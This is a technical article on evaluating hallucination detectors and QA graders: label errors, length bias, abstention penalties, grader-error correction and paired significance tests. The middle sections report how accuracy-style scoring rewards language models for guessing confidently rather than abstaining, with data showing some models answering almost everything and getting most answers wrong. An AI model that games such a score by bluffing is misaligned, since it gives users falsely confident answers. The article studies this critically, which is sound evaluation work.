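The researchers also tested an 11-billion-parameter model that decides whether one text implies another. They used it to check whether the accepted answer implied the response, and it labeled nearly every response a hallucination. On Llama's responses, it made 155 false alarms out of a possible 166 and missed one hallucination. Across the three models' responses, between 98% and 99% of its errors were false alarms.

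ROUGE-L did better, with kappas between 0.40 and 0.48, but only after the researchers picked the threshold that best fitted the human labels. That threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the commonly used 0.3 and 0.5, because the responses were long. A 48-word response that contains a one-word accepted answer has a ROUGE-L score of 2/49, or about 0.04. At such low thresholds, most of ROUGE-L's errors were missed hallucinations, because a response could pass by sharing a single word with the accepted answer.

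To test whether additions cause false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 responses that both annotators had found acceptable. A language model cut each one down to its core answer by only deleting words. People checked the shortened responses and threw out two. The mean length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labeled 52.9% of the full responses as hallucinations and 23.2% of the shortened ones. The label changed from hallucinated to acceptable for 45 responses and from acceptable to hallucinated for 4.

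So additions caused more than half of these false alarms, though 32 responses still got the wrong label after the cut. Some of the additions may also need rechecking. One response says that Greek and Roman sculptors painted statues with a technique called "flesh-toning", which does not appear to be an established name for any ancient technique, but both annotators accepted it. It is hard to check every detail in a 50-word response, and a strict judge that flags such a response may occasionally be right.

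Long responses were harder to label. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the three judges closest to the main annotator differed from the human label on 4% to 5% of responses of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete responses of 96 tokens or more. The second annotator also agreed less with the main one on the 29% of responses that the length limit cut off mid-sentence.

The accepted answers are another source of error. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA contains incorrect ones, and annotators who start from the list may repeat these errors. The study therefore provides strong evidence about true additions but little about how often the list omits a correct answer. NQ-open probably has more such gaps than TriviaQA, whose lists include every alias that Wikipedia records.

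### ROUGE-L labels on NQ-open

*The Illusion of Progress* re-evaluates hallucination detectors on NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered the questions, and the researchers labeled each response twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge could call a response correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

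Three people then graded 200 of Mistral's responses to NQ-open. In this table, precision is the share of flagged responses that people also judged wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that the grader flagged.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

In one passage the paper describes ROUGE-L as having high precision and missing many hallucinations, but these figures show the opposite. ROUGE-L caught nearly all the wrong responses because it flagged nearly everything. The figures fit a sample in which people judged 70 responses wrong and 130 right. ROUGE-L would then have flagged 67 of the 70, but also 100 of the 130. The judge would have flagged the same number of wrong responses and 24 of the right ones. (With these counts, the agreement figures are Cohen's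 kappas.)

According to the paper, the researchers chose the 200 responses because ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed about them, which makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary responses. But the two graders can't have disagreed on all 200. If they had, exactly one of them would have flagged each wrong response, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.914. By the counts above, the graders agreed in flagging at least 64 of the 70 wrong responses. An error rate for the whole benchmark can't be calculated from this sample.

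The results for all 3,610 questions are a better guide. When Mistral was told to answer as briefly as possible but given no examples, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of its responses and the judge accepted 39.0%. With five sample answers in the prompt, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8% for Mistral, and 28.1% and 29.2% for Llama. So the error ROUGE-L introduces depends heavily on whether the model keeps its answers short, which Mistral often failed to do despite the instruction.

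### How the detectors' scores changed

The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on Mistral's NQ-open responses, again without sample answers in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states vary between several answers to the same question. Effective rank measures how many dimensions those states spread over within one answer. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the response and treats longer responses as more likely to be wrong.

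| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length beats every other detector and semantic entropy comes last of these five. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy comes first.

The paper's best-known figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which scored 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The researchers divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual for a drop, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage describes the loss well, because a detector that guesses already scores 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

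No detector except response length had a larger drop in AUROC in any of the study's tests. For Llama on NQ-open, by contrast, the AUROC of perplexity fell only from 0.709 to 0.700. The AUROC of another detector, length-normalized entropy, rose from 0.521 to 0.605.

Length does carry some information about correctness. Mistral's wrong responses tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, perhaps because a model that makes a mistake then elaborates on it. When the prompt included sample answers, the average length of several responses to the same question gave an AUROC of 0.730 for Llama on NQ-open, the same as semantic entropy, while perplexity scored 0.767. For Mistral, average length scored 0.683 and semantic entropy 0.734. Any new detector should therefore have to beat length, although the better detectors usually do once the labels are sound.

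The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's responses, without changing their content, and recalculated AUROC with ROUGE-L labels. On NQ-open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, even though repeating a sentence adds no new information about the facts.

### When label errors change the ranking

Wrong labels do not always put detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a grader flips each label with probability *p*, whatever the response says. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the effect on a detector whose true AUROC is *A*:

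Measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

The formula is easy to derive if half the responses are right. In a pair with one response labeled right and one labeled wrong, both labels are correct with probability (1 − p)², and the detector then puts the pair in the expected order with probability *A*. Both labels are flipped with probability p², and the probability of the expected order is then 1 − *A*. Otherwise the responses are both right or both wrong, and the probability of the expected order is 1/2. Adding up the three cases gives the formula.

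If a grader flips 10% of the labels, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 will have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66, so the better one still ranks first. The drop is larger when either right or wrong responses are rare. If 90% of responses are right, the same 10% of flips lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.65, because half of the responses labeled wrong are actually right. The order of the detectors still doesn't change, except by chance in a small sample.

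The order of the detectors can change when the grader's errors are related to something a detector also measures. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, and their main example is length. ROUGE-L tends to reject long responses, and many detectors treat long responses as uncertain. Some detectors do this because they multiply the probabilities of all the words, and the product shrinks with every word.

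An invented example with four responses shows how strong the effect can be. It compares a detector that measures only length with one that perfectly separates right responses from wrong ones.

| Response | Length detector | Perfect detector | True label | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | Low | Low | Right | Right |
| Long and right | High | Low | Right | Wrong |
| Short and wrong | Low | High | Wrong | Wrong |
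| Long and wrong | High | High | Wrong | Wrong |

With the true labels, the length detector has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. With the ROUGE-L labels, only one of which is wrong, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.83.

Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested eight detection methods on four datasets and four models, changing only the rule for labeling responses. Response length alone did about as well as the real detectors under ROUGE and similar rules, but came last when a language model judged the responses. They also had four people label each of 450 responses, and the language model judge and AlignScore agreed best with those human labels.

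The next best rule was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts a response if it contains every word of the accepted answer in the right order. Extra words don't lower the score, so this rule has no bias against long responses. But like containment, it lets a model pass by listing several guesses.

A judge can share a bias with a detector too. Some detectors ask a language model how confident it is in an answer. If the same model also provides the labels, it may be wrong about the same facts in both roles, which would make the detector look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn about this, although they expect the effect to be small because judges make fewer errors. Similarly, a probe trained on labels that penalize length can learn to detect length, and it will then score higher on a test labeled by the same rule.

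### Choosing labels that favor a method

Because rankings depend on the label rule, a researcher could try several rules and report the one that most favors a new method. To measure how much this would help, Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 detection methods using the average over several judges, then using the most favorable label rule for each method. Perplexity was among the top three in 12.5% of the tests with the average, and in 44.4% with the most favorable rule. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. A researcher could also favor one method unintentionally, for example by copying a threshold from an earlier paper.

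They recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and reporting the mean. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's average AUROC could reach 0.04. Using four judges cut it roughly in half.

Averaging grades from several judges reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share, such as those caused by gaps in a list they all follow. If every judge sees only "Peking", every judge may reject "Jicheng". The mean grade would then be wrong, and the small standard deviation would make it look reliable.

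The size of that variation matters when comparing recent detectors. Bhatnagar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.884 on NQ-open for their probe on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.858 for the best earlier detector they tested. On Gemma-3-4B the scores were 0.860 and 0.858. Because they used only one judge, the 0.002 difference on Gemma is far too small to mean anything. The 0.026 difference on Qwen could also depend on the choice of judge, although changing the judge would probably move both detectors' scores in the same direction.

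### What later studies have changed

Several newer studies have stopped using ROUGE to label hallucinations. Bhatnagar and colleagues label answers with GPT-4o instead because they consider string-matching rules unreliable. *CHORD* (2026), a detector study, replaces ROUGE-L with a judge, citing the recent re-evaluations.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests how label errors affect detectors for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers corrupted 15% of the labels in different ways. Random flips made detectors look worse than they were, because many fell on easy cases that the detectors had classified correctly. Labels from a weak language model or a dissenting annotator did not have this effect, presumably because their errors were concentrated on the hard cases. Random flips therefore simulate a real grader's errors poorly. Detectors fine-tuned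 on data with label errors also performed worse.

Papers that use judges still label hallucinations differently. The judge in *CHORD* sorts responses into correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, much like the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, but *CHORD* then groups abstentions with correct answers. This choice can change the hallucination rate considerably. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-open questions. Its hallucination rate was 70.8% with refusals counted as hallucinations, and would have been 51.6% under the rule in *CHORD*.

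## Scoring refusals and measuring the grader's own error

A test score is usually the average of the item grades. A system that matches the list on 1,805 of NQ-open's 3,610 questions therefore scores 50% under exact match, whether its other responses are false answers, abstentions or correct answers missing from the list. Guessing instead of abstaining can't lower this score. In the original NQ it could, because null was sometimes the correct output.

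### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues made this into a general argument in 2025. They call a grader binary if it gives every response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. However unsure a model is, at least one answer has a nonzero chance of earning the point. That answer's expected score equals that chance, so abstaining, which always scores 0, is never the best choice.

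A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Developers choose training methods partly by benchmark scores, so they may end up selecting models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge rate replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

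Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) update the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where they compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They gave each model the questions alone, then again with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
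| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but is wrong nearly four times as often. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from caution rather than a lack of knowledge. That caution was mostly justified. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points, which suggests that about 9% of the extra answers were right.

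The comparison shows that accuracy favors a model that guesses, but it doesn't establish that accuracy-based benchmarks made o4-mini guess. Other parts of training could have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train language models. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so reward models would still favor confident answers if the benchmarks changed.

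Not every wrong answer is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point using the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception may have high confidence in it, and would then give the same answer under any scoring rule.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

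p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Call this threshold *t*. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Some entrance exams in India use such penalties, and the American SAT used to. A benchmark can get the same effect by awarding *t* points for an abstention and none for an error.

Wei and colleagues had already suggested penalizing wrong answers on SimpleQA in 2024. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and none of the eight models they tested came close. They admitted that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. A mistake about what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

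Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A single model can then do well at every penalty by answering more or less often. They tested this on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The table gives mean scores without and with the method.

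| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the method for all four models if they scored accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four if they used a penalty. The penalty has this effect whether or not the prompt states it. Stating it helps most when the model answers only once. GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 with a single answer, but only from 0.28 to 0.30 when it also uses the consistency check.

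The researchers also report that the method helps when the stated penalty is zero. In that test, however, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result provides little evidence about abstention.

Stating the penalty did not make the models decline to answer often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The check can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives both times.

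Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics differ from ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A test with unstated penalties set to suit each question would show whether a model can judge how much a mistake matters, but someone would have to choose those penalties.

### The SimpleQA F-score

SimpleQA's headline score gives some credit for abstaining without an explicit penalty. Let *c* be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *a* the share that it attempts. Its accuracy on attempted questions is then *c*/*a*. The F-score is the harmonic mean of *c* and *c*/*a*:

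F = 2 · c · (c/a) / (c + c/a) = 2c / (1 + a)

Suppose the model now also answers a further share *d* of the questions and gets a fraction *p* of them right. The new score is

F′ = 2(c + pd) / (1 + a + d)

This is higher than *F* if 2*c* + 2*pd* > *F*(1 + *a*) + *Fd*. Since *F*(1 + *a*) equals 2*c*, the condition reduces to

p > F/2

Wei and colleagues show only that a guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is above one half. The true threshold is *F*/2, which can't exceed one half because *F* is at most 1, and is much lower for most models. With an F-score of 0.35, a guess with an 18% chance of being right raises the expected score. With an F-score of 0.10, a chance of just over 5% is enough, so weaker models can gain from less likely guesses.

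GPT-5-mini's results fit the rule. Its F-score without the instruction to guess was 0.234, which gives a threshold of 11.7%. When told to guess, it got about 9% of its extra answers right. That is below the threshold, so its F-score should have fallen, and it did, to 0.220, even though its accuracy rose.

The 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified from Haas and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. The models are old, but the arithmetic would be the same for newer ones. The share of wrong answers is the share attempted minus the share correct. The last column is the share correct minus the share wrong, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

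| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 |

GPT-4o ranks above Claude Opus 4 by F-score, although it answered 62.6% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 16.3% for Claude Opus 4. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 moves from seventh to fourth among the 13 models tested, and GPT-4o drops from fifth to ninth. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.33, so Claude Opus 4 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

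Claude Opus 4 could have raised its F-score by guessing. If it had answered every question it declined and got 15% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 28.9, and its share of wrong answers from 16.3% to 71.1%.

The F-score is still better than accuracy in this respect, since it puts GPT-5 mini just ahead of o4-mini. Calling every response that is not correct a hallucination is the worst choice. It would give Claude Opus 4 a hallucination rate of 80.8% and GPT-4o a rate of 65.6%, which reverses the order of their actual error rates. All these figures depend on what the judge counts as an abstention, and grading in SimpleQA Verified is lenient toward responses that list several guesses.

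### Checking the grader against people

So far we have assumed the grades are correct. To find out how often they are, people need to grade a random sample of each system's responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often the grader wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts a response. If abstentions affect the score, both the people and the grader need a third category for them, besides correct and incorrect.

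Many papers report only agreement or Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their overall share of "right" verdicts but assigned them at random. Two people graded NQ-open responses for Kamalloo and colleagues and agreed on 86.4% of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a closely related version of kappa, was 0.73, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. An automatic grader with a kappa near 0.73 on such questions does roughly as well as a second person.

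Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are right. One grader's only mistakes are rejecting 10 of the right responses, and another's are accepting 10 of the wrong ones. Both agree with people 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.8, but the first reports a score of 40% and the second 60%.

How the sample is drawn also matters. In what they describe as an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA responses, 100 for each of the three grades, and disagreed with the grader on two. This measures how often each grade is correct, which can be high even if the grader rejects many right answers. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, had 8.6% of its responses graded correct and 90.5% graded incorrect. If one in 100 of those "incorrect" grades were mistaken, the grader would be rejecting nearly a tenth of the model's right answers.

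### Correcting the score

If we know both error rates, we can correct the score. Let *x* be the true accuracy, *s* the share of right responses that the grader accepts, and *w* the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The measured score *m* is then

m = sx + w(1 − x)

and solving for *x* gives

x = (m − w) / (s − w)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. If a judge accepts 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, and gives a score of 60%, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 62.5%.

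An uncorrected judge tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones. Its score is too high for any system with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for any system above that. It also shrinks the differences between systems, so two systems that are really 10 points apart get scores only 6 points apart.

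The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because *s* and *w* come from a limited sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

[ m(1 − m)/n + x² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − x)² · w(1 − w)/n₀ ] / (s − w)²

Here *n* is the number of test questions, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of right and wrong responses that people labeled. In the example with a corrected score of 62.5%, suppose the test has 3,610 questions and people labeled 100 right and 100 wrong responses. The 95% interval is then plus or minus about 5.7 points. If *s* and *w* were known exactly, it would be plus or minus 2 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small labeled sample.

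Averaging 200 human grades from a random sample, without the judge, would give an interval of about 6.7 points either way. In this case the judge's 3,610 grades therefore improve only a little on the 200 human ones, though a more accurate judge would help more.

### Prediction-powered inference in ARES

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score differently. It takes the judge's average on all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's grades on the labeled ones:

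x = (judge's average on all responses) + (human average − judge's average on the labeled sample)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of all responses. In a labeled sample of 300, the judge accepts 58% and people accept 66%. The corrected score is 60 + (66 − 58), or 68%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's grades less weight when they are poor, and in the extreme case uses only the human grades.

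In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) apply the method to systems that answer from retrieved documents. They first have a language model write questions and answers, some deliberately wrong, from a collection of passages. They use these to train three small judges, which check whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant. They then use human labels to correct each judge's average. They tried between 25 and 400 labels and found that they needed at least 150.

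In one test, the faithfulness judge was right on only 62.5% of responses, but the corrected average was 47.8%, compared with a true value of 45.8%. As with AutoAIS, a grader that is unreliable on individual responses can still give a useful average.

ARES also needed few labels to compare systems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems with success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points, and used one set of 300 labels for all of them. On questions from NQ, ARES ranked all nine in the correct order by answer relevance. Labeling 150 responses from each system, 1,350 in all, gave a less accurate ranking.

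The mock systems were an easy case because they differed only in how many right and wrong examples the researchers had put in each, so the judge would make much the same kinds of errors on all of them. Real systems also differ in how they write, which could change the kinds of errors the judge makes.

### Why one correction cannot serve every system

Manual re-grading by Kamalloo and colleagues shows how much the error rate can vary. Assuming exact match accepted no wrong responses, a system's exact-match score divided by its score from human graders is the share of its correct responses that exact match accepted.

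| System | Exact match | Human grading | Share of right responses recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |
| FiD | 47.8% | 64.8% | 74% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 69% |
| InstructGPT with sample answers | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| InstructGPT without sample answers | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |

A correction based on FiD would raise the score of InstructGPT without sample answers from 12.6% to only 17%, although human graders gave it 71.4%. A correction based on that version of InstructGPT would give FiD an accuracy of 271%. Even among the retrieval systems, which all give short answers, a correction based on DPR would leave FiD-KD 8 points too low.

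A language model judge also makes grading errors. When InstructGPT graded its own answers, it scored the long ones too high and the short ones too low, so the long answers ranked above the short ones, the reverse of the human ranking. A single false-acceptance rate and a single false-rejection rate can produce both scores only if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which sharing a correction made a comparison much worse. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

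| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points | |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gives a confident result in the wrong direction. Separate error rates avoid this, but the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction right but overestimates the size of the lead.

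The judge was very weak here. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *s* − *w*, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. This judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's responses and 0.38 on Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *s* − *w*, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor. String matching scored about 0.76 in the largest re-grading of NQ-open, so a comparison there is less likely to go so badly wrong.

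A correction that prediction-powered inference estimates on one system can also be wrong for another, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones from any system. It scores a system with a true accuracy of 70% at 66%, which is 4 points too low, and one with a true accuracy of 90% at 82%, which is 8 points too low. Adding the first system's 4-point correction to the second system's score would leave that score 4 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula would correct both scores exactly.

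Rejecting right answers also undermines penalties for wrong ones. Suppose an answer is worth giving under perfect grading only if its chance of being right is above *t*. If a grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and no wrong ones, that threshold rises to *t*/*s*. Exact match recognized 74% of FiD's right answers, so with a penalty of 3 the threshold would be 0.75/0.74, which is more than 1. A system like FiD would do best to abstain on every question, even when it was certain of the answer. Designers of benchmarks with incomplete lists should therefore fix the grading before they introduce penalties.

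### Sampling error and paired comparison

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a score *x* on *n* randomly chosen questions, the 95% interval is approximately

x ± 1.96 × √( x(1 − x)/n )

For the 71.4% that InstructGPT scored on 301 questions, this is 5.1 points either way. On all 3,610 questions it would be about 1.5 points.

Grading more questions doesn't reduce the grader's error. FiD's exact-match score on the 301 questions has an interval from about 42% to 53%, well below the 64.8% that human graders gave it. Grading all 3,610 questions by exact match narrows the interval to less than 2 points either side of 46.5%, which is just as far from the human score.

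When two systems answer the same questions, it is a mistake to compare their separate intervals. Many questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which is better. Let *u* be the number of questions that only the first system gets right and *v* the number that only the second gets right. The difference in scores and its approximate 95% interval are

(u − v)/n ± 1.96 × √( u + v − (u − v)²/n ) / n

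When humans graded the answers, InstructGPT with sample answers scored 2.7 points higher than the next-best systems, a lead of about eight questions. If we treated the two scores as independent, the interval for the difference would be plus or minus 7 points. If we pair the two systems' grades by question, the interval depends on how often those grades differ, as these invented counts show.

| Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Difference and 95% interval |
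|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.7 ± 2.0 points |
| 44 | 36 | 2.7 ± 5.8 points |

The lead would be fairly convincing in the first case and could easily be chance in the second. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth, so researchers should release the grades for each question.

Kalai and colleagues use a paired permutation test. For each question, a program randomly decides whether to swap the two systems' grades, then recalculates the difference in their scores. It repeats this 200,000 times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. GPT-5-mini's lead of 1.6 points when both models guessed had a probability below 1% by this test. An unpaired comparison of single responses to the 4,326 questions would give 1.6 ± 1.7 points, which looks inconclusive. (The researchers seem to have averaged two responses per question, which also reduces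 the noise.)

Fiedler uses the bootstrap for corrected scores, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time. To compare two systems, the program has to draw whole questions, with both systems' grades, to keep the benefit of pairing. It also has to redraw the human-labeled responses, because the error rates are estimates too.

### What to report with a score

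Fiedler gives a checklist for studies that use a judge. Most of it applies to string matching as well, and tests with abstentions need a few additions. A report should state:

- **The questions:** which test set and how many questions, how the researchers chose them if they used only some, and when someone last checked the accepted answers.
- **The grader:** the matching rule and clean-up, or the judge's exact version and full prompt, and how the software extracted the answer from the response.
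- **The three shares:** correct, wrong and abstained, for each system, with the rule for what counts as an abstention. With these, readers can apply whatever penalty suits them.
- **The incentive:** the formula for any combined score, and whether the model knew about the penalty.
- **The human check:** for each system, how many responses people graded, how the researchers drew the sample, whether the graders saw the accepted answers, and both error rates with their intervals. Kappa is a useful addition but can't replace the error rates.
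- **The correction:** whether the score is raw or corrected, by which method, and whether the labels came from the same system.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval, with a note of whether it covers only the choice of questions or the grader's errors too, and a paired interval for every comparison.

If the error rates are high, or clearly differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favorable result. When one system leads by two or three points on a few hundred questions, that will often mean reporting a tie.
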